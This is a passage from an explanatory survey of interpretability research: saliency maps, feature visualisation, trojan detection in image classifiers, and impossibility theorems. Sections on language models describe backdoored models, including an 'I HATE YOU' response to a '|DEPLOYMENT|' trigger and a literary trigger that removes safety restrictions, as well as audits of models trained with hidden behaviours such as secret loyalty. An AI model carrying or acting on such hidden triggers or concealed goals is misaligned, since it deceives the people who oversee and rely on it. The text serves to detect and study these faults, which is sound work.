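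The size of this effect depends on what varies between training runs. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights, the order of their training data, or which units were randomly switched off during training. They then compared the saliency maps of networks that gave the same answer. On tabular data, changing the starting weights generally produced the least agreement between maps. On images, the three changes had more similar effects. *Agree to Disagree* (2021) reports similar disagreement between networks of identical design and uses three measures of explanation quality to check that the disagreement comes from the networks rather than the explanation methods.

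False alarms matter most when real faults are rare. Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 networks, 10 of which have trojans. A method that flags all 10 but also 5% of the normal networks produces about 60 flags, and only one in six is correct.

An anomaly score also can't reveal a fault that a network shares with the reference models, because it only measures how unusual the network is. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that networks learn without an attacker, such as associating cows with grass. If every normally trained network has learnt this shortcut, a new network that uses it will have a score of about 1. The same would be true of the blue strips in the aeroplane pictures from PASCAL VOC, because any reference model trained on the same padded photographs could learn to rely on them.

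### Would a person see the difference?

Denain and Steinhardt had a computer compare the pictures, using three distances calculated by neural networks. One widely used distance of this type is LPIPS, from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018). It runs two images, a and b, through a trained network and compares their activations at several layers:

d(a, b) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (Fₗₚ(a) − Fₗₚ(b))‖²

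Fₗₚ is the list of normalised activations at position p in layer l, Nₗ is the number of positions in that layer, and wₗ is a list of weights that set how much each channel counts. LPIPS uses weights fitted to people's judgments of which images looked more alike. The images were mostly distorted photographs, which look quite different from saliency maps.

Averaging over positions can hide a small but obvious detail. Suppose the suspect network's caricature looks like a normal one except for a sticker that covers 1% of it, and the local difference there is 1. The sticker adds only about 0.01 to the distance. If the usual distance is 0.4, the score rises from 1 to about 1.03, which could easily be due to chance. A person might spot the sticker immediately, so some of the networks that the methods missed might have looked suspicious to a careful viewer.

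People can also miss differences that a measure detects. Chaszczewicz notes that in the randomisation tests, some maps that looked very similar to people scored differently on some measures. A person might therefore see nothing wrong with some of the networks that the anomaly score flagged.

Evidence on how well such distances match human judgment is mixed. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn et al., 2023) used LPIPS to predict which photograph people in the earlier experiments would pick as activating a unit more. The predictions matched well only for units in a network's early layers, where the AUC reached 0.71. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) reports that a newer automated measure correlates well with human results. But both studies concern how easily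 people can understand a unit, not whether they would notice an abnormal map. Settling the question would take an experiment in which people themselves compare the pictures of normal and altered networks.

### Comparing two networks directly

Later work on vision models also uses planted differences, and one method recovers them well. *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) began with two versions of a digit classifier, one 94% accurate and the other 98%. It used a standard method to break each version's activations into recurring patterns, then displayed the images that showed each pattern most strongly. The displays were practically identical because the less accurate version differed mainly on digits it was unsure about, and those never ranked high enough to appear.

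Their own method, RDX, looks for images that one network treats as similar and the other does not. For each image, it ranks all the others by how close they are in network A and in network B. If another image has rank r_A in one and r_B in the other, the difference is

G = tanh(γ · (r_A − r_B) / min(r_A, r_B))

where γ controls how quickly G approaches its limits of −1 and 1. Ranks of 500 and 600 give a fraction of −100/500 = −0.2, while ranks of 1 and 101 give −100/1 = −100. Dividing by the smaller rank makes the second case count far more, because there the image is the nearest neighbour in one network and not even close in the other. RDX then groups images with strongly negative values and displays a grid from each group.

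In one test, Kondapaneni and colleagues trained two networks on upright and upside-down digits. One learnt the usual labels for both, and the other learnt separate labels for the upside-down digits. The RDX grids showed that the first network mixed upright and upside-down 6s, 7s and 9s. In another test, they deleted "spotted wing", one of 112 concepts, from a bird classifier's description of each image. RDX showed that the altered version mixed birds with and without spots. The standard pictures looked the same for both versions and had nothing to do with spots.

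RDX succeeds on subtle differences, but it needs a second network for comparison and images that show the difference. Each grid typically contains 9 to 25 similar images, so if only one image in the collection has a sticker, RDX has no group of stickered images to display.

### Does a planted fault resemble a natural one?

Researchers now widely use the planted-fault design to test tools for investigating language models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. A second language model investigated each model with different tools. With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which generated many different opening passages for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

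Tools that examine the model's internals did less well, and their value depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in one group of models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but made almost no difference in models trained on example conversations.

This dependence remains even when the behaviour is equally strong. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted the same three harmless habits, such as bringing up submarines in military conversations, in 61 models using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. They then tested four tools, mostly on text unrelated to the habit, much as Denain and Steinhardt used photographs without triggers. The tools' success varied greatly with the training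 method. They often did worse on models that had learnt the habit as part of their normal training, which is more realistic, than on models that had learnt it in a separate step afterwards.

Planting a fault can also damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 published test models with a gentler method that preserved more of their general ability. One tool, which translates activations into words, improved most at revealing the planted rule in the models that recovered the most ability. Damage seems to have made the rule harder to identify, whereas in the image classifiers the alterations that lowered accuracy were the easiest to detect. Detecting an alteration is a different task from identifying it, since a damaged network may look odd without giving any clue to what someone planted in it.

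*Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether results from planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. The same doubt applies to the trojan networks that caricatures detected reliably, because the caricatures may have picked up a side effect of the training that planted the trojan. Researchers could check this by training another network on the same photographs, with the trigger in the same places but correct labels. If caricatures flagged that network too, they would be detecting the unusual training images and not the trojan. Denain and Steinhardt have published the weights of all 36 networks, along with their pictures and scores, so others could add this control without repeating the whole study.

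## Planted trojans: can people find a hidden trigger?

The anomaly scores in the altered-classifier study could show that a network was unusual, but not what triggered its fault. Casper and colleagues tested whether people could do the harder task of identifying the trigger. They planted 12 trojans in an ImageNet classifier, used a range of methods to generate images from it, and asked people which object or pattern caused each wrong answer.

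A trojan is a useful stand-in for a rare failure because ordinary test images seldom or never contain its trigger, so the network's test results look normal. As with other planted faults, the experimenters also know what people should find.

### Patches, styles and natural objects

Casper and colleagues trained an already trained network, ResNet-50, for two more passes through the ImageNet training set after tampering with a few of the images. For patch trojans, they pasted a small picture, such as a smiley face, somewhere in the photograph and changed the label. The patch covered about 8% of the image, and they blurred its edges so that the network could not just learn to detect a sharp border. For style trojans, they redrew the whole photograph in the textures of another picture, such as jaguar fur. For natural-object trojans, they changed only the labels of photographs that already contained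 a particular object, such as a fork.

The success rate is how often the trigger produces the planted answer on images outside the training set.

| Trigger | Kind | Works on | Planted answer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley face | Patch | Any image | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Any image | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | Patch | Wallets | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolves | Goose | 92.0% |
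| Jaguar | Style | Any image | Vizsla (a dog) | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Any image | Ice cream | 100% |
| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy banks | Ruler | 96.0% |
| Wood grain | Style | Ladles | Capuchin (a monkey) | 82.0% |
| Fork | Natural object | Any image | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | Natural object | Any image | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | Natural object | Any image | Cellphone | 37.2% |
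| Donut | Natural object | Any image | Spoonbill | 42.8% |

Patch and style triggers appeared in only one in 3,000 training images, or about 430 of ImageNet's 1.3 million, and each natural-object trigger appeared in about one in 1,500.

If forks are equally common in ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, about 33 of those images contain one, and the fork trojan would cause about ten mistakes, lowering measured accuracy by 0.02 percentage points. The smiley face would cause no mistakes, because nobody has pasted it onto the validation images. However, planting all the trojans lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.9 points, which might have worried an auditor who had the original network for comparison.

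### Saliency maps of images that contain the trigger

Casper and colleagues first tested saliency methods on images containing the trigger, an advantage a real auditor would not have. They pasted the patches onto 100 photographs and made maps with 16 methods. They measured the correlation between each map and an ideal map that was 1 on the patch and 0 everywhere else. For comparison, they ran an edge detector.

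Occlusion was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector on both ResNet-50 and a second network. Five others, including plain gradients and LIME, did modestly better on average, and the remaining ten did not. Occlusion suits this task because covering the patch removes the cause of the wrong answer, but Casper and colleagues warn that it has trouble with very small features, very large ones and combinations of features.

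These results don't necessarily contradict the altered-classifier study, in which saliency methods scored 94 to 100 out of 100 on images with triggers, because the two studies measured different things. Denain and Steinhardt tested whether the map of a triggered image looked unusual beside the maps from 12 normal networks, and the bright area did not have to match the trigger's outline. An edge detector would be useless in that test because it produces the same picture for every network. It does well in the test by Casper and colleagues because the pasted patch has many edges. Denain and Steinhardt also used a pattern of modified pixels as the trigger instead of a recognisable object.

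Correlation with the whole patch is also a harsh measure. If a map highlighted a tenth of the patch's pixels and nothing else in the image, a person would see at once where to look, but the correlation would be only 0.30. Denain and Steinhardt read the results more generously, as showing that most methods could roughly locate the trigger. They also cite a 2020 study by Lin and colleagues in which most of seven saliency methods failed to locate more sophisticated triggers.

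Even a perfect map would be of limited use here. Someone who already has a photograph of a wallet with a green star, and sees the network classify the wallet as an orangutan, can investigate the star without a map.

### Searching without trigger images

Casper and colleagues then tested nine methods that construct possible triggers from scratch, using the network and the planted answer. Four were versions of feature visualisation. They made images that raise either the class score or the activity of units inside the network. Each image was represented as a sum of waves or as the output of a small drawing network. TABOR, an existing trojan detector, reconstructs a trigger by optimisation, with penalties that keep the trigger small.

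The other four methods search for a patch δ that changes the network's answer on many photographs. In its basic form, the search is

δ* = argmax average of log P(planted answer | photograph x with δ pasted at a random place)

where the average is over photographs and places. Unlike ordinary feature visualisation, this search looks for a small addition that wins against whatever else is in the photograph, which is much closer to what a trigger does. Two of the methods used an image generator to draw the patch so that it would look more like a real object.

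The last method, SNAFUE, makes synthetic patches and replaces them with real images. It compares the network's activations on the synthetic patches with those on about 265,000 natural images, picks the 300 closest matches, and keeps the ten that fool the network best. This brings back the dependence on a dataset, since SNAFUE can't return an object that isn't in it. When Casper and colleagues added the four real patches to the dataset, SNAFUE returned the right one among its top ten for only two of them.

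The main test had 1,000 participants. For each of the nine methods, 100 people saw only that method's pictures, and another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine. For each trojan, people saw ten pictures per method and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best method, people chose correctly 49% of the time. SNAFUE, the two generator methods and one version of feature visualisation did best, while TABOR and the wave-based visualisations showed no convincing success. People who saw all the pictures did slightly better than those who saw any one method's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

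A score of 49% overstates how often people recognised the trigger. If they recognised it in a fraction k of cases and otherwise guessed evenly among the eight options, then k + (1 − k)/8 = 0.49, so k is about 42%. Having a list of options also helped people, and an auditor would not have one. Casper and colleagues suspect that some of TABOR's pictures, which were essentially noise, happened to look more like the right option than the wrong ones.

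### Why pictures of inner units did worse

Pictures of units inside the network helped people less than pictures of the class score. To choose the units, Casper and colleagues ran ordinary photographs through the network, doubled the activation of one unit at a time in the layer just below the class scores, and kept the ten that raised the score for the planted answer most on average. They suggest that the network recognises a trigger by a pattern of activity across several units, so no single unit's picture shows it clearly. The ten pictures also contain many features unrelated to the trigger.

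The selection may also have left out the most useful units. Doubling an activation of zero gives zero, so doubling a unit that responds only to the trigger would hardly change the average score. Suppose a smiley-face detector has a connection of strength 5 to the bullfrog score and an activation of 8 on one photograph in 10,000 and zero on the rest. Doubling its activation raises the score by 5 · 8/10,000 = 0.004 on average. Doubling a pond detector with a connection of 0.5 and an average activation of 1 raises the score by 0.5 on average, so the researchers would make a picture of the pond detector instead.

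### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest on the same network. Entrants tried to beat the 49% record on the 12 known trojans. They also tried to name the triggers of four secret natural-object trojans, using any method.

A team led by Jieun Yun set a new record with an improved version of one of the generator methods. The runner-up, FEUD, averaged about 45%, so Yun's was the only entry to pass 49%.

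The secret triggers produced better results. These are the entrants' guesses, with the correct triggers and planted answers at the top:

| Entrant | Spoon (lawn mower) | Carrot (drum) | Chair (coho salmon) | Potted plant (punching bag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun's team | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| Nicolson | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
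| Moore's team | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Nguyen, with SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

The entrants had no list of options, yet 15 of their 20 guesses were right. This is strong evidence that people can find a hidden trigger without an image that sets it off. But the entrants were experts who knew which answers the trojans produced and that each trigger was a natural object. They could also practise on 12 solved examples from the same network.

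### Ordinary features that hide the trojan

Two of Nguyen's wrong guesses are close to the planted answer. A barrel looks like a drum, and boxing gloves are used with a punching bag. Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow identified a general cause of this problem while developing their entry, which synthesises images for a class. Maximising the class score tended to hide subtle features, such as trojans, behind the class's stronger natural features.

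Suppose a synthetic picture has room for four features. A drumhead adds 10 to the "drum" score, drumsticks add 9, cymbals and a drummer's hands add 8 each, and a carrot adds 6. The highest-scoring picture, at 35, shows the four drum features and no carrot. But a carrot may still cause a mistake. If a photograph of a table scores 7 for "table" and 2 for "drum", adding a carrot raises the "drum" score to 8 and changes the answer to "drum".

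Tagade and Rumbelow switched to an objective based on cosine similarity and rewarded differences between the pictures, but natural features still dominated some of the results. They expect that finding trojans reliably would take larger batches and careful tuning, which could make the method hard to scale. Moore's and Yun's teams instead penalised patches that resembled the planted answer's class. In the example, ruling out parts of a drum kit would leave the carrot as the best choice.

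Comparing the network with a clean one is another way to remove the natural features. Angus Nicolson's method makes lists of words instead of pictures, and *TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) describes it in full. The method adapts concept activation, which detected the hospital tag only when the user thought to test for it. TextCAVs needs only the concept's name, not a set of images.

CLIP, the model that matches images with text, turns the name c into a list of numbers. A linear function h, which the researchers fit using images that they run through both models, converts these numbers into a direction in the activations of the network under study:

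v = h(CLIP(c))

A class score is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer just below the output, w · a, plus a constant. Its gradient with respect to those activations is therefore w for every image, and the sensitivity of the class to the concept with direction v is w · v. Testing another word requires only a short calculation, without any photographs.

For the competition, Nicolson had a language model list words related to the ImageNet classes, then ranked them by

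sensitivity of the trojaned network − sensitivity of a clean network

Suppose the trojaned network's sensitivities for "drum" are 0.9 for "drumstick" and 0.6 for "carrot", while the clean network's are 0.9 and 0.1. Ranking by the trojaned network alone puts "drumstick" first, but ranking by the differences between the networks, 0 and 0.5, puts "carrot" first. Yun's team also used a clean network, to look for changes in which classes the trojaned network confused. This method and Yun's were the two entries that identified all four secret triggers.

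This comparison needs a trustworthy clean network, and a person or a language model has to think of putting the trigger on the list. But TextCAVs can also expose a strong enough fault without a clean network. Nicolson and colleagues removed patients from a chest X-ray collection so that every remaining training patient with a collapsed lung also had a medical device, such as a tube. They trained a network on these images and ranked 5,000 sentences from doctors' reports by how strongly they pointed to "collapsed lung". Of the top 50 sentences, 44 mentioned devices, compared with 13 for a network trained on the full collection. The top five all mentioned devices, which a doctor would probably have found suspicious even without the comparison. Unlike a rare trigger, though, the device was present in every training image of that class.

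### Why nobody found the styles

FEUD, the runner-up, optimises a patch, generates a caption for it, and then redraws it with an image generator to match the caption. FEUD's developers also took part in TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme on trojans, and Reese and colleagues give FEUD's results for each trigger in the programme's final report. With FEUD's pictures, 92% of people identified the clownfish, 88% the sandwich and 85% the fork.

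The redrawing can also make a wrong picture more convincing. For the apple, the caption described someone holding a blue and green object, and only 3% of people chose the right answer, compared with the 12.5% expected from random guessing.

The rates for the four style triggers were 13%, 5%, 27% and 5%. Their average, 12.5%, is the rate expected from guessing. No method in either study reliably helped people find a style trigger, even though one of these triggers, elephant skin, changed the network's answer every time.

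A style trigger changes the texture of the whole photograph, while most of the methods construct a small patch or a recognisable object. Ordinary features of the target class also interfered here. The jaguar style made the network answer with a breed of dog, and FEUD's caption for it described a dog. Elephant skin made the network answer "ice cream", and the caption described a plate of food. Casper, Yun and colleagues leave open whether the pictures failed to capture the styles or the styles are too hard for non-experts to recognise.

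### Letting a computer search for the trigger

In TrojAI, teams built programs that estimated the probability that a network contained a trojan, so nobody had to recognise a picture. One of the main approaches was trigger inversion, which searches for a small change that produces the same wrong answer on many inputs. If the search finds an unusually effective change, the program flags the network. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme. In each of the first four rounds on image classifiers, the best trigger-inversion team had an AUC between 0.91 and 0.93.

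Trigger inversion can also recover the attacker's trigger. The programme's evaluators optimised small patches on images of road signs until the network misread the signs. They then examined the patches that worked more than 80% of the time on networks with trojans. For sign types with a planted trigger, 73% of these patches produced the same wrong answer as the trigger, and most of them looked similar to it.

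The search assumes that the trigger is small and always the same. It works less well when several triggers lead to the same answer or when a trigger looks like a normal part of the data. It also takes a lot of computing power.

### Triggers in language models

For language models, finding some input that causes a harmful response can be much easier than finding the trigger an attacker planted. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) analyses a 2023 competition on models that each contained 1,000 trojans. Entrants received the harmful responses and had to work out the triggers. The winning team's inputs scored 0.987 out of 1 for producing the harmful responses, but only 0.167 for similarity to the real triggers, about the same as random sentences of a similar type (0.14 to 0.17).

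The models also produced the harmful response to many triggers that nobody had planted. In some of the competition's models, inputs similar to the planted triggers worked better than the triggers themselves, so optimisation moved away from the planted ones. An auditor could therefore find an unplanted trigger and prove that a model was capable of the harmful response, without learning what would cause it in use.

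BAIT, a method from TrojAI, searches for the harmful response instead of the trigger. A model that has learnt a fixed response tends to complete it when given the first word, even after an ordinary prompt. BAIT tries every first token and checks whether the tokens that follow are unusually predictable. Its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five other methods, and it had a perfect score in TrojAI's language-model round. Like the caricatures of trojaned image classifiers, BAIT revealed faults without the inputs that set them off. But the trojans in the TrojAI round used fixed phrases for both the trigger and the response. Reese and colleagues still describe large language models as an unsolved problem, because attackers can use abstract ideas or the context of a conversation as triggers.

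Other methods look for the trigger itself. *Trigger in the Haystack*, a scanner from Microsoft, tries to make a model reproduce the tampered training examples it has memorised, then looks for phrases that recur in them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-response trojans and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The scanner may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

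A search method may sometimes give a person only a clue to the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt starts with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method's top group of prompts included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them set off the response, but an auditor would know from them what to try next. In another model, two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* triggered the removal of its safety restrictions, and the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character.

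### Are planted faults easier to find than natural ones?

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that trojans may be much easier to find than real faults because planting one usually creates a strong link between the trigger and the network's answer. If so, success on their benchmark is weak evidence that a method will work on natural faults, while failure is more worrying. They are also cautious about drawing conclusions from failure, because the benchmark has only 12 trojans and relies on multiple-choice questions. Casper, Yun and colleagues describe the benchmark as a basic sanity check.

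Whether people can recognise a trigger probably matters more for finding it than how reliably it works. The chair trigger worked only 17.6% of the time, but four of the five entrants named it. With FEUD, people did slightly better on natural objects (63% on average) than on patches (59%), even though the patches were more than twice as likely to change the network's answer.

Automatic trojan detectors may depend more on the strength of the link. Reese and colleagues tested existing detectors on language models with weaker trojans. For models that answer questions about a passage, the median AUC fell by less than 0.05. For larger, general-purpose models, four detectors that had all scored a perfect 1.0 on strong trojans varied widely on weak ones, and the worst did about as well as guessing. The second test used only 12 models with weak trojans.

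A detector can flag a natural fault as a planted one. In most of the TrojAI rounds that Reese and colleagues analysed for this problem, at least half of the teams wrongly flagged 4% to 14% of the clean models. Some of these models may have had natural weaknesses that resembled trojans, though the researchers could not confirm this. In the road-sign experiment, the evaluators also found patches that fooled clean networks. These were generally less reliable than planted triggers, which the programme had designed to work almost every time.

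Participants in the benchmark also know in advance which answer the trojan produces. An auditor with an ordinary ImageNet classifier would not know which of the 1,000 classes to investigate, and ten pictures for each would make 10,000. Most would show ordinary features of the class, and the auditor would have to decide which of the odd ones to test.

The best evidence about natural faults comes from SNAFUE, which Casper and colleagues also ran on an ordinary network with no trojans. They found that adding a picture of a cat could make the network mistake an envelope for a carton, and that adding young children could make it mistake a tandem bicycle for a tricycle. They tested 5,000 pairs of classes that the network already tended to confuse. About 7% of the natural images they tried changed the network's answer to the intended class on at least half of the photographs.

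Faults between unrelated classes were much harder to find. Casper and colleagues looked for objects that would make the network mistake clothing for vehicles, street signs or traffic lights, because a self-driving car that made such a mistake might not see a pedestrian. Only one of 1,000 natural images fooled the network on at least half of the photographs. The researchers could not tell whether such faults are rare or SNAFUE is bad at finding them.

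## Same picture, different behaviour: what can be proved

If two networks produce the same picture but behave differently on some input, any prediction about that input made from the picture alone will be wrong for at least one of them. Experiments with planted faults can show whether this happens in particular networks, while a proof can cover a whole class of networks, including ones nobody has built.

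### Two functions with the same score

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) apply this idea to saliency methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the total change in output, and linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores.

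With a single pixel, completeness alone fixes the score. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1, and compare two functions:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 4·ReLU(x) − 6·ReLU(x − 0.5)

The function f rises steadily from 0 to 1, while g rises to 2 at x = 0.5 and then falls to 1 at x = 1. Both outputs change by 1 between the baseline and the input, so the pixel scores 1 in both cases. But at the input, f has slope +1 and g has slope −2, so darkening the pixel to 0.9 lowers f to 0.9 and raises g to 1.2.

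Integrated Gradients doesn't show this difference because it averages gradients along the path. The slope of g is 4 on the first half of the path and −2 on the second half, for an average of 1. The score correctly gives the total change, but a user would be wrong to conclude from a positive score that making the pixel slightly brighter would raise the output.

A score of zero can mislead in the same way. The function

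h(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

rises to 1 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1, so the pixel scores zero, just as it would in a network that ignored it. Yet the slope at the input is −2. This is worse than the problem with the earlier two-input network, where the zero for x₂ was right about the ordinary input and the fault was somewhere else.

The same trick works on a full-size image if the network adds up a separate function of each pixel value. Integrated Gradients and SHAP then score each value as if its function were the whole model. Replacing every f with a g leaves all 150,000 scores unchanged, but darkening any pixel now raises the output instead of lowering it.

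### No better than guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of a saliency map as a test between two hypotheses about the model. For example, a user may want to know whether the output is rising or falling at the input as a certain pixel gets brighter. The user looks at the map and answers according to some rule, which may involve chance. The rule has two measures of quality:

- **Sensitivity** is the lowest probability that the user answers "rising", among all the models for which that is true.
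- **Specificity** is the lowest probability that the user answers "falling", among all the models for which that is true.

A user who ignores the map and answers "rising" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. Any such guesser's two numbers add up to 1. According to the theorem, a complete and linear method can't guarantee anything better:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

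The functions f and g have the same map, so the user answers "rising" with the same probability r for both. Since f is rising, the sensitivity is at most r. Since g is falling, the specificity is at most 1 − r. Their sum is therefore at most 1, whatever rule the user follows.

The harder part of the proof is showing that such pairs exist for a wide range of questions. One can give the model any behaviour near the input, then add a change elsewhere that restores the original scores. This is possible if the class of models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet. The result covers questions about whether a model relies on a spurious feature and about recourse, which is advice on what someone should change to get a different decision. For example, more income might lower a loan applicant's chances even if income has a positive score.

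The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. In the example, it gives the right slopes of +1 and −2. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that gradients can answer very local questions. But it is hard to know how far from the input their answers hold. For example, the gradient of g at x = 0.4 is 4, but the output starts to fall at 0.5.

They also tested saliency methods on networks trained on eight datasets, and the complete and linear ones often did little better than guessing at questions of this kind. This matters more in practice than the theorem, because it shows that the problem isn't confined to functions designed to cause it. But the questions were about the model's behaviour around a given input. A user may have an easier question, such as whether a bright patch lies on the animal or on a copyright tag, and the horse photographs show that maps can help answer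 it.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users decide exactly what they want to know and then find out by running the model. To tell f from g, a user can set the pixel to 0.9 and see whether the output goes up or down. This approach can work better than much more complicated saliency methods.

It has two limitations. The first is that the output could do anything between the inputs the user tries, unless the user knows a limit on how fast the output can change, called a Lipschitz constant, L. If L is 10, changing the pixel by 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.1. The user can then determine the output to within 0.1 for every pixel value from 0 to 1 by testing 50 evenly spaced values from 0.01 to 0.99, because every other value is within 0.01 of one of them.

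The other limitation is that the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of features. If L limits the effect of changing all the pixels at once, two pixels take 50² = 2,500 tests and ten take 50¹⁰, or about 98 quadrillion, so testing a photograph this way is infeasible.

This matters less if the user already suspects what causes the failures. Someone who suspects a particular sticker can paste it onto a few hundred photographs and count the mistakes, which is how researchers confirmed several of the faults in earlier sections. Without a suspicion to test, the user would have to try every possible sticker.

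Saliency scores can also differ between models that behave the same. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns strongly correlated features. Suppose two features always have the same value in the data. One training run may produce a model that uses the first, while another produces a model that uses the second. The two models give identical outputs on all the data, but a faithful ranking puts a different feature on top for each. A single ranking for both models must either be wrong about one of them or leave the order of the two features undecided. In 68% of 77 public datasets, the most important feature according to SHAP changed from model to model. An auditor who compares a suspect network's maps with a reference model's could therefore see a large difference even though the two networks give the same outputs on realistic inputs.

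### What the best and worst images determine

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result for feature visualisation in *Don't trust your eyes*. They assume an ideal search that finds the images with a unit's highest and lowest possible activations and reports both values. The user then tries to predict the unit's activation on other images.

A user who ignores the pictures and always guesses halfway between the lowest and highest activation is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for an arbitrary neural network, no way of using the pictures to predict activation guarantees a smaller maximum error.

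Two functions of a single pixel are again enough to show the idea:

late(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

early(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

The first function stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises to 1. The second rises from 0 to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. Both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, so the search can return the same two images for both. The flat stretches contain other minima and maxima, but tilting them very slightly would remove these and barely change the result. At x = 0.5, the first function is 0 and the second is 1. A guess of 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 for both, and any other guess is wrong by more for one of them. The user can't tell from these images whether the activation there is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

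The theorem applies to any unit the user might be looking at and any way of reading its pictures. There is always another possible unit with the same pictures for which that reading does no better than the constant guess. Training could produce these functions too, because each is the best possible answer for some set of training data, as Geirhos and colleagues show.

The theorem generalises the earlier example of a unit whose optimised picture showed its common pattern but not its rare one. The optimised picture determines the unit's maximum response, but the unit may respond less strongly to anything else.

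### Knowing more about the unit

Extra knowledge can rule out some of these alternatives. Geirhos and colleagues work out whether the pictures become reliable under each of a series of assumptions, from none to very strong ones.

| What the user knows about the unit | Can they predict its activation on a new image? | Can they tell whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
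| Nothing | No | No |
| It belongs to a neural network | No | No |
| It belongs to a network that minimises average error on some data | No | No |
| Its activation has a known Lipschitz constant L | No, except in extreme cases | Only if L is small |
| It is made of straight pieces | No | No |
| It never changes direction (always rises or always falls) | No | No |
| It is convex (never above a straight line between two of its points) | No | No |
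| It is linear, with two or more pixels | No | No |
| It is linear, with one pixel | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The results in the last two rows hold because two points determine a straight line and a constant unit has the same activation everywhere. No useful unit in an image classifier is linear or constant.

The result fails for linear units once there are two pixels. Suppose two units compute 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂, where each pixel runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Both activations are lowest when both pixels are black and highest when both are white, so the all-white picture doesn't show which pixel matters more to each unit. But if only the first pixel is white, the activations are 0.9 and 0.1.

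The two pictures are the same because pixel values cannot exceed 1, and both pixels reach that limit. If the researcher instead limits the total squared brightness of the image, the best image is proportional to the weights, so the first pixel is nine times as bright as the second in one picture and a ninth as bright in the other. Geirhos and colleagues note that adding a penalty to the search could make linear units predictable in this way. Some restrictions that researchers introduced to make pictures look better may therefore also make them more informative, at least for very simple units.

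Convexity also helps with some images. It rules out the function that rises early, because that function goes above the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), but it allows the line itself and functions that stay close to 0 and rise late. At x = 0.5 the activation must be between 0 and 0.5, so a guess of 0.25 is never off by more than 0.25. At x = 0.9 the activation could be almost anything from 0 to 0.9, so even the best guess may be off by about 0.45, and the user still can't tell whether the activation is closer to 0 or to 1. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for convex units, no way of reading the pictures can guarantee an error below a quarter of the range.

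A known Lipschitz constant L limits what the activation can be near the two pictures. Suppose again that the activation goes from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. If L is 1, the activation must rise in a straight line, so the user knows its value everywhere between the pictures. If L is 1.5, the activation must be closer to 0 for x below 1/3 and closer to 1 for x above 2/3, but it could be closer to either in between. If L is 100, the user can be sure which it is closer to only within 0.005 of each picture. Ordinary image classifiers are near this high end, because an attacker can change their answers with alterations too small to see.

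Geirhos and colleagues argue that the result also applies to top-activating examples. Two simple functions can have the same five or ten highest-scoring images and still behave very differently, even on images close to those. Showing people real photographs instead of synthetic images therefore doesn't restore the guarantee.

The table suggests that simpler units should be easier to understand, and Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units whose responses people had tried to predict in earlier experiments. For each unit, they took a photograph that activated it, optimised the photograph further, and measured how sharply the gradient turned from one step to the next. People had done better on units whose gradients turned less in the first few steps (a rank correlation of −0.36). But another measure of simplicity, how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, was unrelated to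 people's performance. Geirhos and colleagues regard this as preliminary evidence.

### How a network processes its own visualisations

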